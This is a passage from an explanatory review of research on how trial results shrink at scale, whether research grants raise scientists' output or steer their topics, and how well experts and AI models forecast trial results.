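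Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. In an example from an earlier version of the study, some academic trials approached people in person, while government agencies often sent letters. The 70% depends on a statistical model of which results get published, so it is less certain than the two averages. The study did not follow the same nudges from a small trial to a large one. Most of the gap seems to be an error in the published average, and only some of it could be a loss from working at scale. A city that read about a gain of 8.7 points and got 1.4 should not assume its staff did a bad job. The smaller gain may still be worth having, since a letter to 100,000 people would cost very little and prompt 1,400 more of them to act.

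### What changes when a programme grows

Even an effect measured accurately in a trial can shrink or reverse when everyone gets the programme. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of a farming method that raises cocoa yields. If farmers in a trial grow 20% more, they earn about 20% more, because their extra cocoa is too little to affect the world price. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method and the price falls by 30%, farmers' revenue falls by 16% (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), although chocolate buyers gain. The GiveDirectly trial could check for price effects because it covered hundreds of villages, but most trials are too small to do this.

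*Scaling Nudges* (2025) notes that trials of nudges have given inconsistent results and that effects at scale have been smaller than expected. It examines the roles of baseline motivation and substitution, where people replace one activity with another. A reminder may help people who already want to exercise and do little for everyone else, so a trial among gym members could be a poor guide to the effect of a city-wide campaign. If people go to the gym instead of running, the rise in gym visits overstates the gain in exercise.

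Recruiting a wider range of people would make a trial better at showing what would happen if the programme expanded. But results vary more in a mixed group, so the trial would need more people to have the same statistical power, according to World Bank slides on Vivalt's findings. Vital City, a New York policy journal, lists several possible reasons why a larger trial might then find no effect: the original finding was a false positive, the world has changed, or staff delivered the programme badly. A funder would respond differently to each, so it needs records of what staff delivered as well as the final result.

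### The objection that trials ask small questions

The economist Lant Pritchett thinks much of this effort is misplaced even when the results hold in other places. In *Randomizing Development* (2019), he mocks a debate over whether donors should give poor families chickens or cash. He argues that countries escape poverty through national development, meaning a more productive economy, a more capable and responsive state, and more equal treatment of citizens. He finds that differences in median consumption account for over 98% of the variation in poverty rates between countries and over time. No country with a median income above about $3,000 a year, adjusted for local prices, had more than 10% of its people in extreme poverty.

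Median consumption and the poverty rate are bound to move closely together because both describe the same distribution, so the correlation between them is less informative than it looks. The figures show that growth matters a great deal for poverty, but not that donors or researchers know how to produce growth.

Ogden (2020) says in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* that trial advocates have mostly not replied directly to such criticism, but have changed their practice in response. The Kenyan teacher trial, for example, tested whether a government could run the reform. Bold and colleagues argue that trials can identify obstacles to expansion, and point to large deworming campaigns as evidence that governments can sometimes take over what charities have tested. J-PAL now presents the teacher trial as a lesson about those obstacles.

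This is a better answer to the complaint that trials ignore politics and government capacity than to Pritchett's point about priorities. Ravallion (2019) also argues that insisting on trials biases what gets evaluated.

Whether to fund a trial or research on growth depends on the chance of success as well as the size of the benefit. Suppose a research project has a one in 1,000 chance of permanently raising national income by 1% in a country with a $400 billion economy. Its expected benefit is $4 million a year. A trial with a one in ten chance of improving a programme by $50 million a year has an expected benefit of $5 million a year. If the research had a one in 500 chance instead, its expected benefit would be $8 million a year, well above the trial's. Pritchett believes that trial advocates greatly underestimate the chance that growth research succeeds and overestimate how often governments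 act on trials, but neither side has good measurements of these probabilities.

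## Do research grants make scientists produce more?

Funders have rarely awarded research grants by lottery, so most of the evidence on their effects comes from comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. Lists of grantees' successes are easier to find but hard to interpret. Grantees of the European Research Council (ERC), which runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme, have won seven Nobel Prizes and four Fields Medals. But the ERC's reviewers look for outstanding scientists, many of whom would have done outstanding work with other funding. According to *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023), earlier reports on the scheme did not compare winners' careers with those of rejected applicants.

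### The NIH cutoff

The best-known near-miss study is *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011). It uses all applications from 1980 to 2000 for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and counts the applicants' later publications and citations. Outside scientists score each proposal, and the NIH mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out, so an applicant's chance of a grant falls steeply at the cutoff.

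The line does not fully determine who gets a grant, however. The NIH sometimes turns down a proposal above the line or funds one below it, and some unsuccessful applicants revise their proposals and win in a later round. Evaluators call this imperfect compliance, and it biases both of the obvious comparisons. Comparing everyone just above the line with everyone just below it makes the effect of a grant look too small, because some of those below the line have grants. Comparing applicants who got grants with those who didn't brings back selection bias, because people who win at the second attempt are probably not typical of those who failed at the first.

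The remedy is to divide the jump in output at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of funding. Suppose that 80% of applicants just above the line end up with a grant, and that this group publishes an average of 14.5 papers over five years. Of those just below the line, 30% end up with a grant, and the group averages 14.0 papers. A difference of 50 points in the chance of funding came with a difference of half a paper, so the effect of a grant is

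(14.5 − 14.0) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 1 paper

The cutoff serves as an instrumental variable, like the strict and generous review panels in the first section. The estimate therefore applies only to applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they fell. It doesn't cover leading researchers whom the NIH would have funded even if they had missed the cutoff.

The figures above are invented, but the real estimate was similar. A grant of about $1.7 million led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 7% rise, which implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers without it. An ordinary regression produced a similar estimate, so selection bias among these applicants was probably small. Ghirelli and colleagues describe the effects on both publications and citations as statistically insignificant.

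### Money from elsewhere

Taken at face value, the result means that the NIH paid $1.7 million for each extra paper. Jacob and Lefgren offer a kinder explanation, which is that scientists who lose an NIH grant find money somewhere else. The correction for imperfect compliance deals with losers who later win the NIH grant, but a loser with a foundation grant still counts as unfunded. Let e be the number of papers the money adds for someone who would otherwise have none, and s the share of losers who fully replace it from other sources. The study will then find

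measured effect = e × (1 − s)

A measured effect of one paper could mean that the grant adds one paper and no rejected applicants replace the money, or that it adds five papers and 80% of rejected applicants replace the money.

There is good evidence that s is well above zero. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) points out that most of the applicants whom the NIH turned down had other funding, and that winners were less likely to get money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). But this doesn't show how much of the $1.7 million the rejected applicants replaced, so the value of s is unknown.

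Which explanation is right matters for the NIH's budget. Closing the programme would do science little harm if grants have little effect. But if rejected applicants are relying on other funders, closing it would send thousands more applicants after the same foundation grants, and most would get nothing. Even near the funding cutoff, a rejected applicant who wins a foundation grant may be taking it from another scientist. In that case, the comparison understates what the NIH grant added to science as a whole, because it omits the papers the other scientist would have written.

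Some studies better fit the explanation that scientists would have done the research even without funding. Ashish Arora and Alfonso Gambardella found that NSF grants raised the output of younger economists but not of senior ones. The senior economists may have had other funding, or they might have done the research without any, since much of economics needs little equipment. In a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary teams, Ghirelli and colleagues found that applicants' publications rose by 43% whether or not they won. Putting together a team and a proposal may itself have made applicants more productive, an effect that comparing winners with losers would not detect. Or scientists may apply when they already have a promising project.

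### Papers by trainees and staff

A count of the lead scientist's papers also misses much of what a grant pays for. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022), Sattari, Bae and colleagues used payment records from 72 US university campuses to identify everyone who worked on NIH projects, from professors to students and technicians. They collected everything these people published, whether or not it came from the project. When a lab's funding rises by $100,000, about three quarters of the extra direct spending goes on people.

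An extra $100,000 was associated with about 0.8 more papers by people in the lab, and more than half of the increase came in the third year. Only about 0.12 of a paper per $100,000 acknowledged the grant. The largest increase was in papers without the lead scientist as an author. At this rate, $1.7 million would yield about 14 extra papers, compared with the one that Jacob and Lefgren found by tracking only the applicants.

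The effect is small relative to what the labs were already producing. The people attached to an average lab published 27 papers a year, so 0.8 of a paper is about 1% of three years' output, for an increase of more than a quarter in the average lab's funding. The study compares each lab with itself in years of higher and lower funding, without a cutoff or lottery to determine who got the money. Papers barely rose in the years before the money arrived, which is reassuring, but reviewers may still have recognised labs that were about to publish more.

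A lab with a new grant might hire a postdoctoral researcher who would have written the same papers in another lab, and the study would count those papers as a gain. Adjusting for the number of employees did not change the results much, but this does not account for where the new employees would otherwise have worked.

### Near misses in other countries

If other funding explains the small NIH effect, grants should matter more in countries with less other funding. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) studies Norway, where one research council is the main funder in every field. *The Impact of National Research Funds* (Benavente, Crespi and colleagues, 2012) studies Chile's national science fund, FONDECYT. Ghirelli and colleagues used the same kind of design to study everyone who applied for an ERC grant between 2007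 and 2013.

| Funder | Other funding | Effect on papers near the cutoff | Effect on citations near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, United States | Plentiful | About 1 more in five years (7%) | None detected |
| ERC, Europe | Available | None detected | None detected |
| Research Council of Norway | Scarce | 5.1 more articles, against an average of 9.1 for unfunded applicants | Large increase |
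| FONDECYT, Chile | Scarce | Increase | None detected |

The pattern is roughly what displacement would produce, and an even more extreme case also fits it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an emergency programme gave grants to more than 28,000 scientists who had almost no other source of funding, and Ina Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled their publications. Still, these countries differ from the United States in many ways besides the supply of grants.

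The Norwegian estimate also looks suspiciously large. Funded applicants published 12.1 articles between two and four years after applying, and unfunded ones published 9.1, a gap of 3. Selection bias normally makes the raw gap bigger than the true effect, but here the estimated effect is bigger than the gap. That could happen if applicants near the cutoff gain more from a grant than the strongest applicants do. It could also happen if the cutoffs are inaccurate. Adda and colleagues had to infer them from the grades of successful proposals because the records did not fully show which panel had judged which application.

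The fund's rules may partly explain why papers increased in Chile but citations did not. FONDECYT does not treat a project as complete until the lead researcher shows that its results have gone to an indexed journal. This gives grantees a reason to write papers whether or not anyone will cite them. The grants were also small, at about $50,000 per project for most of the period.

A near-miss study of the Dutch Technology Foundation, which Adda and colleagues summarise, found that grants from a programme open to all disciplines had no effect on publications, but grants from calls on set themes had a significant effect.

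The Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main source of money for basic research, makes only about 100 awards a year, so comparing proposals near the cutoff gives imprecise results. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues compared six proposals on either side of each cutoff and estimated that funding raised output by about 12%, but the 95% interval ran from roughly a 25% fall to a 70% rise. For their main estimates, they instead used all 1,263 second-round proposals from 2003 to 2008, adjusting for the teams' past records and the panels' rankings. Their published paper (2018) reports 6 to 15% more publications and 11 to 22% more citation-weighted papers. In the working paper, leaving out the panels' rankings halved the estimated effect on citations, from about 22% to 11%. Jason Gush worked for the society that runs the fund.

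Ghirelli and colleagues compared ERC applicants near the funding cutoff and found that grants had no significant effect on the number or quality of papers up to nine years later. But their difference-in-differences analysis of all the applicants found lasting gains in five fields, including chemistry and medicine, which seemed to come from the top-ranked winners. Both results could be right, since the comparison near the cutoff measures only the effect on marginal applicants, and the strongest applicants may gain more. However, the difference-in-differences result would also appear if reviewers gave the top places to people whose careers were already accelerating.

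Scientists could easily differ so much that an average is misleading. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for research money, and inferred from their answers how productive they believed they were. Within a broad field, the professor at the 90th percentile came out about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Because the choices were hypothetical, the researchers treat this spread as a plausible upper bound.

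### More papers and better papers

A recent study of education research found that output rose without a matching rise in citations. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, linked 8,715 NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020 with 84,519 publications by the lead scientists. They compared scientists who had received their first award with scientists who had not yet received one but later would. This staggered difference-in-differences design avoids comparing winners with people who never win, who may be a very different group.

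Researchers published more after an award in all four NSF divisions studied. Citations per paper and average journal standing did not improve, and many of the estimates were negative, especially in later decades.

A grant can lower a scientist's average citations per paper without making the research worse. A scientist who would have written ten papers averaging 20 citations might use a grant to write twelve averaging 18, which raises total citations from 200 to 216. Citation counts also miss part of the audience for education research, because teachers and colleges rarely cite anything. However, grants may not have caused all of the gain in publications, because scientists tend to win their first award when their careers are already going well.

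Sattari and colleagues found a similar pattern in biomedicine, where average citation impact hardly changed as a lab's funding rose. Most of these studies suggest that money buys more papers of about the usual quality. Norway and New Zealand are the exceptions, but neither has a near-miss estimate precise enough to be conclusive.

### Early winners and later money

A grant can also make the next one easier to get. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's Gospel that whoever has will be given more. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt tested it in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), using review scores from a Dutch programme for scientists who had recently finished their doctorates. Over the next eight years, those who had scored just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research money as those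 just below it, a difference of about €180,000.

The early winners' later success did not seem to come from anything they had achieved with the first grant. Reviewers may have taken the award itself as a mark of quality. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for other grants less often after missing one. A funder could cheaply encourage near-miss applicants to keep applying, for example by telling them how close they came.

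Jacob and Lefgren also found that an NIH grant raised the chance of later funding. ERC winners later received more European Union money than near-miss applicants but held no more grants in total, so the rejected applicants seem to have found support elsewhere.

Later grants complicate any long-run estimate. If an early winner publishes more in year eight, some of the extra papers are due to the second and third grants. Most funders also have fixed budgets, so much of the winner's later money would otherwise have gone to other scientists. An extra €180,000 affects the winner's career, but for science as a whole it is mostly a transfer between researchers.

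### Near-miss applicants who did better

In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang followed about 1,200 junior scientists who had applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005 and scored just above or just below the funding line. The two groups went on to publish similar numbers of papers. But over the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

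The weaker applicants may have given up after narrowly missing a grant. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records by more than 10 percentage points. If the people who left would have written fewer hit papers, the average among those who stayed would rise even if nobody improved.

The size of this distortion has a limit. Suppose the two groups were equally good at the start, and a near miss drove out an extra 15% of scientists, none of whom would ever have written a hit. If they would have written as many papers as everyone else, their departure would raise the hit rate of those who stayed to

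13.3 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 15.6%

which is still below 16.1%. The researchers made a similar check by removing low performers from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share of people. The advantage shrank but did not disappear, and they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the work of those who persisted.

That conclusion is plausible, but the margin is small enough to allow other explanations. People who left may have differed in ways that the check did not capture, and scientists who had to find new collaborators or a new topic may have benefited more from that change than from the disappointment. The result also doesn't mean that rejection is good for young scientists in general. With a tenth of the near-miss group gone and the same number of papers per remaining scientist, the group's lead in total hits would be about 9% instead of 21%, and that figure doesn't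 include the loss from the careers that ended.

### Funding further down the list

One response to the near-miss evidence is to fund more of the applicants who just missed. In 2009 an American stimulus law allowed the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded, alongside 458 that met it. Haining Wang (2026) notes in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that the two groups' citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable, even though the extra grants were shorter and smaller. Because both groups received money, the comparison is evidence about whether the cutoff separated better projects from worse ones, but it cannot measure what the grants added.

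Wang's own study is about which rejected proposals a funder should pick. Some funders have tried "golden tickets", which let one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Few funders release the individual scores needed to test the idea, so Wang used 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and compared how often the top papers in each ranking were later cited.

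When the number of places was 10% of the number of papers the conference had accepted, choosing papers by the panel's average score beat choosing those with one unusually keen reviewer by 7.75 citation percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The latter method did about as well as a lottery.

The study looked at finished papers that a conference had rejected, so despite its title, it does not measure the effect of funding. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers. The result concerns which rejected papers go on to attract attention, and a funder would also need to know which projects could not go ahead without its money.

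## Do research grants produce more than papers, and can money redirect a field?

The public pays for medical research mainly to get better treatments, but the scientists who win grants rarely develop those themselves. A count of their papers would therefore miss the drugs that companies develop from their research. For example, Novartis's leukaemia drug Gleevec, which reached patients in 2001, drew on decades of government-funded work on gene mutations and cell signalling, as *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) points out.

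*Funding the Frontier* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of grants track no outcomes beyond papers. Its database connects 7 million grants to later patents, clinical trials and policy documents. These links are good evidence that somebody used the research, but they don't show whether the resulting product would have existed without the grant. Only a few studies have a design that can address that question.

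### Accidental money at the NIH

Azoulay and colleagues found that the NIH's budget rules make some of its funding nearly random. Most of the NIH's institutes cover a disease or a part of the body, but the committees that score proposals specialise in scientific topics. A committee on cell signalling may score proposals about cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Each institute funds its proposals in order of their rank within their committees until its money runs out. A cancer proposal that came third in a weak committee is therefore funded before one that came fourth in a strong committee.

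Suppose that five cell-signalling proposals and five tumour-physiology proposals lie close to the cancer institute's cutoff, and that each asks for $2 million. If chance decided, each topic would expect to win half of its five, or $5 million. In fact two of the cell-signalling proposals get money and three of the others do:

cell signalling: 4 − 5 = −$1 million

tumour physiology: 6 − 5 = +$1 million

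The study uses these windfalls as an instrumental variable for the total funding of a research area, defined as a combination of one disease, one scientific topic and one year. It covers 14,085 such areas between 1980 and 2005 and adjusts for the proposals' scores. A windfall in one year did not predict funding in the year before or after, which suggests that the NIH was not simply steering money to promising areas.

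The researchers then counted private companies' patents that cited NIH-funded papers. They also counted every patent that cited similar research, whoever had funded it, because this total would not rise if the grants merely replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves.

Every extra $10 million produced 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two or three grants. More than half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the funding institute covered, so counting only cancer patents from cancer grants would have missed much of the benefit.

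The 2.7 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 5.3. Simpler comparisons, which adjust for trends in each disease and topic but don't use the windfalls, gave a more precise 3.2. Both estimates also depend on how the researchers assign credit. A typical patent draws on many research areas, and they give each area an equal fraction of it. Giving each area credit for the whole patent would raise the 3.2 to 446. The percentage effect hardly changes with this choice, so it is probably the better figure to remember. In the windfall estimate, 10% more money for an area led to about 4% more patents.

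Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million of grants leads to $14 million to $28 million in drug sales, but they decline to calculate a rate of return. Sales are a poor measure of benefit, since companies also have to pay for trials and manufacturing, and a drug can be worth far more to patients than its price.

### Grants to energy firms

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cutoff will fall. On average, 11 firms compete for 1.7 awards. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department on its renewable and fossil-fuel grants, Howell (2019) compared firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff, using data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between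 1995 and 2013.

The first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%. Employment was 19% higher and revenue 15% higher than they would have been without the grant. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) found that the grant also raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, which is money from investors who buy stakes in young companies, from 10% to 19%. That chance should have fallen if grants were displacing private money.

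The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money, which suggests that the cash mattered. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, therefore considers it unlikely that investors simply treated the award as a sign of quality, as reviewers may have done with the early Dutch grants. A European near-miss study by Santoleri and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. Some firms received an official seal of quality without any money, and their performance did not improve.

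Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. It had no significant effect on employment, wages or revenue. It doubled citation-weighted patents, but this result lost significance when Howell included firms that had won before. Because each competition had so few applicants, the second-stage analysis compares all winners with all losers. This would normally overstate the grant's effect, which makes the weak result more convincing. Howell's NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, suggests this is partly because almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and there were signs that these were the firms with better prospects.

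Howell's comparison covers only the applicants' own results. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan looked for effects on everyone else, using the fact that some US states top up these federal grants by 25 to 100%. Technologies that happened to be popular with firms in those states therefore got extra money. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that each extra $1 million led to about 2.9 more patents worldwide, of which the grant recipients held 26%. Counting only the recipients' patents would put the cost at $1.33 million per patent instead of $340,000. Following citations from those patents would help but still miss about half of the spillovers. The estimate assumes that states did not introduce top-ups just as their local industries were about to grow quickly.

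### The medicines that cite NIH grants

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by nearly 40%. Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat responded with a study in *Science* of what a budget 40% smaller might have meant in the past. They used the NIH's priority lists from 1980 to 2007 to find the grants in the bottom 40%, which they call "at risk", and searched for links between those grants and the 557 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the main results:

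| Link between the drug's patents and the NIH | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link to an NIH grant | 40 | 7% |
| Direct link to an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| Cite at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59% |
| Cite at least one paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

The researchers warn against reading the 51% used in headlines as the share of drugs that would not exist without the grants. A patent may cite a paper as background. A scientist who lost a grant might have found other money, or another laboratory might have made the same discovery a year later. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many drugs patients would have gone without.

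The 51% also depends heavily on how many papers a patent cites. Suppose that at-risk grants produced 40% of all NIH-funded papers, and that a drug's patents cite four NIH-funded papers at random. The chance that at least one of the four came from an at-risk grant is

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

Among the drugs that cite any NIH research, the actual share is 86%. So we would expect a high figure even if no single paper mattered much. The 12% is less likely to arise by chance, but it is still based on citations, which don't show that the research was needed.

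The cut could still do harm. The count leaves out vaccines and other medicines that are not small molecules, as well as research that influenced a drug through a chain of other papers. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that drugs linked to at-risk grants were no less valuable than the rest, so reviewers' low rankings were not a reliable guide to what the NIH could safely drop. If the windfall study's percentage effect held for a 40% cut, private patents would fall by somewhat under a fifth. That estimate is rough, because windfalls are small and a cut on that scale could do disproportionate damage.

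Congress did not adopt the proposal. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that funding delays caused harm, though far less than many had feared, and that the full effects may not be visible for a decade or longer.

### The price of changing topic

A funder may care more about what scientists work on than about how much research they do. The NIH lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

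The method relies on who applies. Myers measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier work, and estimated how the chance of applying depended on that similarity and on the money on offer. In simplified form:

chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money + d × expected rivals

Dividing b by c gives the extra money needed to offset one step away from a scientist's own field. In an invented example, if each step lowers the chance of applying by 2 percentage points and each extra $1 million raises it by half a point, offsetting one step takes $4 million. The last term is necessary because a larger pot attracts more competitors, which puts some people off. Without it, the model would understate scientists' interest in money.

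Scientists strongly preferred calls similar to their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected whether a scientist applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change a research programme by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a shift of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", would cost an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funds.

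Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who had applied when the NIH had less money. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Myers reported in the 2019 article that the change fades after four to five years, but in the 2023 lecture slides that it persists. In Sweden, scientists who applied to a foundation's targeted calls moved towards the topic faster than those who didn't apply. The winners moved no faster than the losers, though, so the applicants may already have been heading that way.

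Targeted calls can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that the extra cost may be more than offset because the scientists who apply to these calls are more productive. But a funder that announces a new priority should expect most applications to come from people already working on something close to it. The estimates come from biomedical researchers with established lines of work. Students who haven't yet specialised might be much cheaper to attract, though Myers did not test this.

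### Longer grants and tolerance of failure

Funders can also change what scientists do by giving them time and letting them choose what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints investigators for several years at a time, allows them to change direction, and tolerates poor results in the first few years. An ordinary NIH grant pays for a project described in advance and is hard to renew if the project produces little.

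Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The charity picks people who are already doing exceptionally well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be misleading. The researchers instead compared 73 of the charity's investigators with several hundred scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled the investigators'. They then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

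Based on the comparison, the investigators published 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often and produced more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The increase in highly cited papers is unusual, since most of the near-miss studies found that grants led to more papers of about the usual quality.

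Matching can only account for what the researchers could measure. The charity's judges interview candidates and hear about unpublished work, so they may have chosen people who were closer to a breakthrough than others with the same publication record. The appointments also brought more money and prestige, not just more time, so even if the whole 96% is a real effect, the study doesn't show how much of it comes from tolerating failure. A trial that gave scientists the same total sum on short or long terms could separate the effect of longer terms from that of more money.

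### Emergency grants after the Soviet collapse

Keeping scientists in a field can cost far less than moving them into one. When the Soviet Union broke up, many scientists left for other work. Ina Ganguli studied an emergency programme, funded by the financier George Soros, that gave about 28,000 scientists roughly $500 each. The grants totalled around $14 million, less than the cost of ten average NIH grants.

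Scientists needed three recent papers in leading journals to qualify, so Ganguli could compare people on either side of that cutoff. The grants more than doubled recipients' publications and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and these effects lasted long after the money ran out. The cutoff is cruder than one based on fine-grained review scores, because someone with three good papers is probably a somewhat better scientist than someone with two. But that difference seems unlikely to explain a doubling of publications.

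Wages partly explain the difference between Soros's $500 and Myers's $4 million, since $500 was a substantial sum to a Russian physicist in 1993. But Soros was also paying people to continue work they already wanted to do, when almost nobody else would pay for it. Both conditions made it more likely that the grants supported work that would not otherwise have happened. The same $500 would have done little for a scientist with a secure salary.

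### Long records and traceable products

Most of these results depend on large samples and on records that other institutions kept for their own reasons. The NIH study used data on 153,076 grants and on patents issued up to seven years after the last grant. Howell had rankings from 19 years of competitions and could look up both winners and losers in patent and census files. Ganguli could find both groups in journals. The study of long-term investigators included only 73 people and leaves the most doubt about selection.

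Researchers could also trace grants to things people use, because papers acknowledge their funders and patents cite papers. But only about 20% of the NIH grants awarded in the early 1980s led within ten years to research that a patent cited. After 20 years, fewer than 5% were linked in this way to an approved drug. A funder with 100 grants could wait two decades and have fewer than five links to approved drugs, too few to tell whether the programme was good or just lucky.

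## Can reviewers and forecasters tell in advance which projects will succeed?

A funder that can't wait twenty years for results has to rely on predictions. Researchers have tested such predictions by asking people, and recently AI models, to forecast the results of trials, and by comparing reviewers' scores for grant proposals with what the funded projects produced. The forecasts have mostly looked more accurate than the scores, but part of the difference comes from how researchers can test each.

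### Forecasts of trial results

In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid thousands of online workers to press two keys as often as they could, under various schemes of pay and encouragement. Before seeing the results, 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work under 15 of the schemes. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, because one expert's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. Widely cited professors did no better than the rest. As a group, the experts beat students and other non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the schemes from best to worst, which is mostly what a funder needs to do when choosing between projects.

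DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt run a website, the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies and anyone can forecast the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which received 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with known results, forecasters on average expected larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were more accurate than other people, though expertise in a study's field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

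Consistent optimism is easy to correct. If past forecasts averaged 0.2 standard deviations and the results averaged 0.1, a funder can halve the next forecast. The Social Science Prediction Platform reports that averaging even a small group of forecasts, shrinking them in this way and giving more weight to people with good records can meaningfully improve study planning.

People are not very good at making such corrections themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) describes an experiment in which PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners forecast the results of a field trial. The researchers told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. Forecasts were too optimistic with or without this information, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to the bad news.

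Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how officials, aid staff and researchers at development-bank workshops changed their minds. The officials expected the largest effects and were the most certain, although they knew the least about the programmes. Everyone then saw new results, some of them hypothetical, and revised their estimates. The standard rule for doing this is

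new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the new study is more precise. It is one half when the two are equally precise, as in the earlier example of a small trial in one school district. Suppose instead that an official expects a programme to raise attendance by 5 points, give or take 2, and a study with a standard error of 6 points finds a gain of 1 point. Then k is only 0.1, and the official should still expect 4.6 points.

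Participants paid too little attention to this difference in precision, and they responded more to good news than to bad. Researchers were about as prone to these errors as officials. Vivalt and Coville estimate that the two biases together could make someone expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies and state a 95% range that is 31% too narrow. People did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval.

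### AI models as forecasters

The newest AI models predict many trial results fairly well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for the effects. To keep the models from simply remembering the answers, Vivalt used only papers released after each model's training data ended. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers:

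| Forecast | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 standard deviations | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The average errors are larger than the medians because a few forecasts were far off. An error of 0.1 is small, but many programmes' effects are small too. In the Kenyan trial of contract teachers, for instance, the difference between the charity's result and the government's was only 0.16.

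The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that would contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models tested, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a funder could use the ranges to decide which programmes most need a trial. However, the sample favours studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Vivalt also mainly compares the models with simple rules rather than human experts.

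Some researchers instead have a model simulate hundreds of survey respondents and compare the answers with and without the treatment. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) did this with GPT-4 for 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean that they lay on a straight line), at least as high as for human forecasters.

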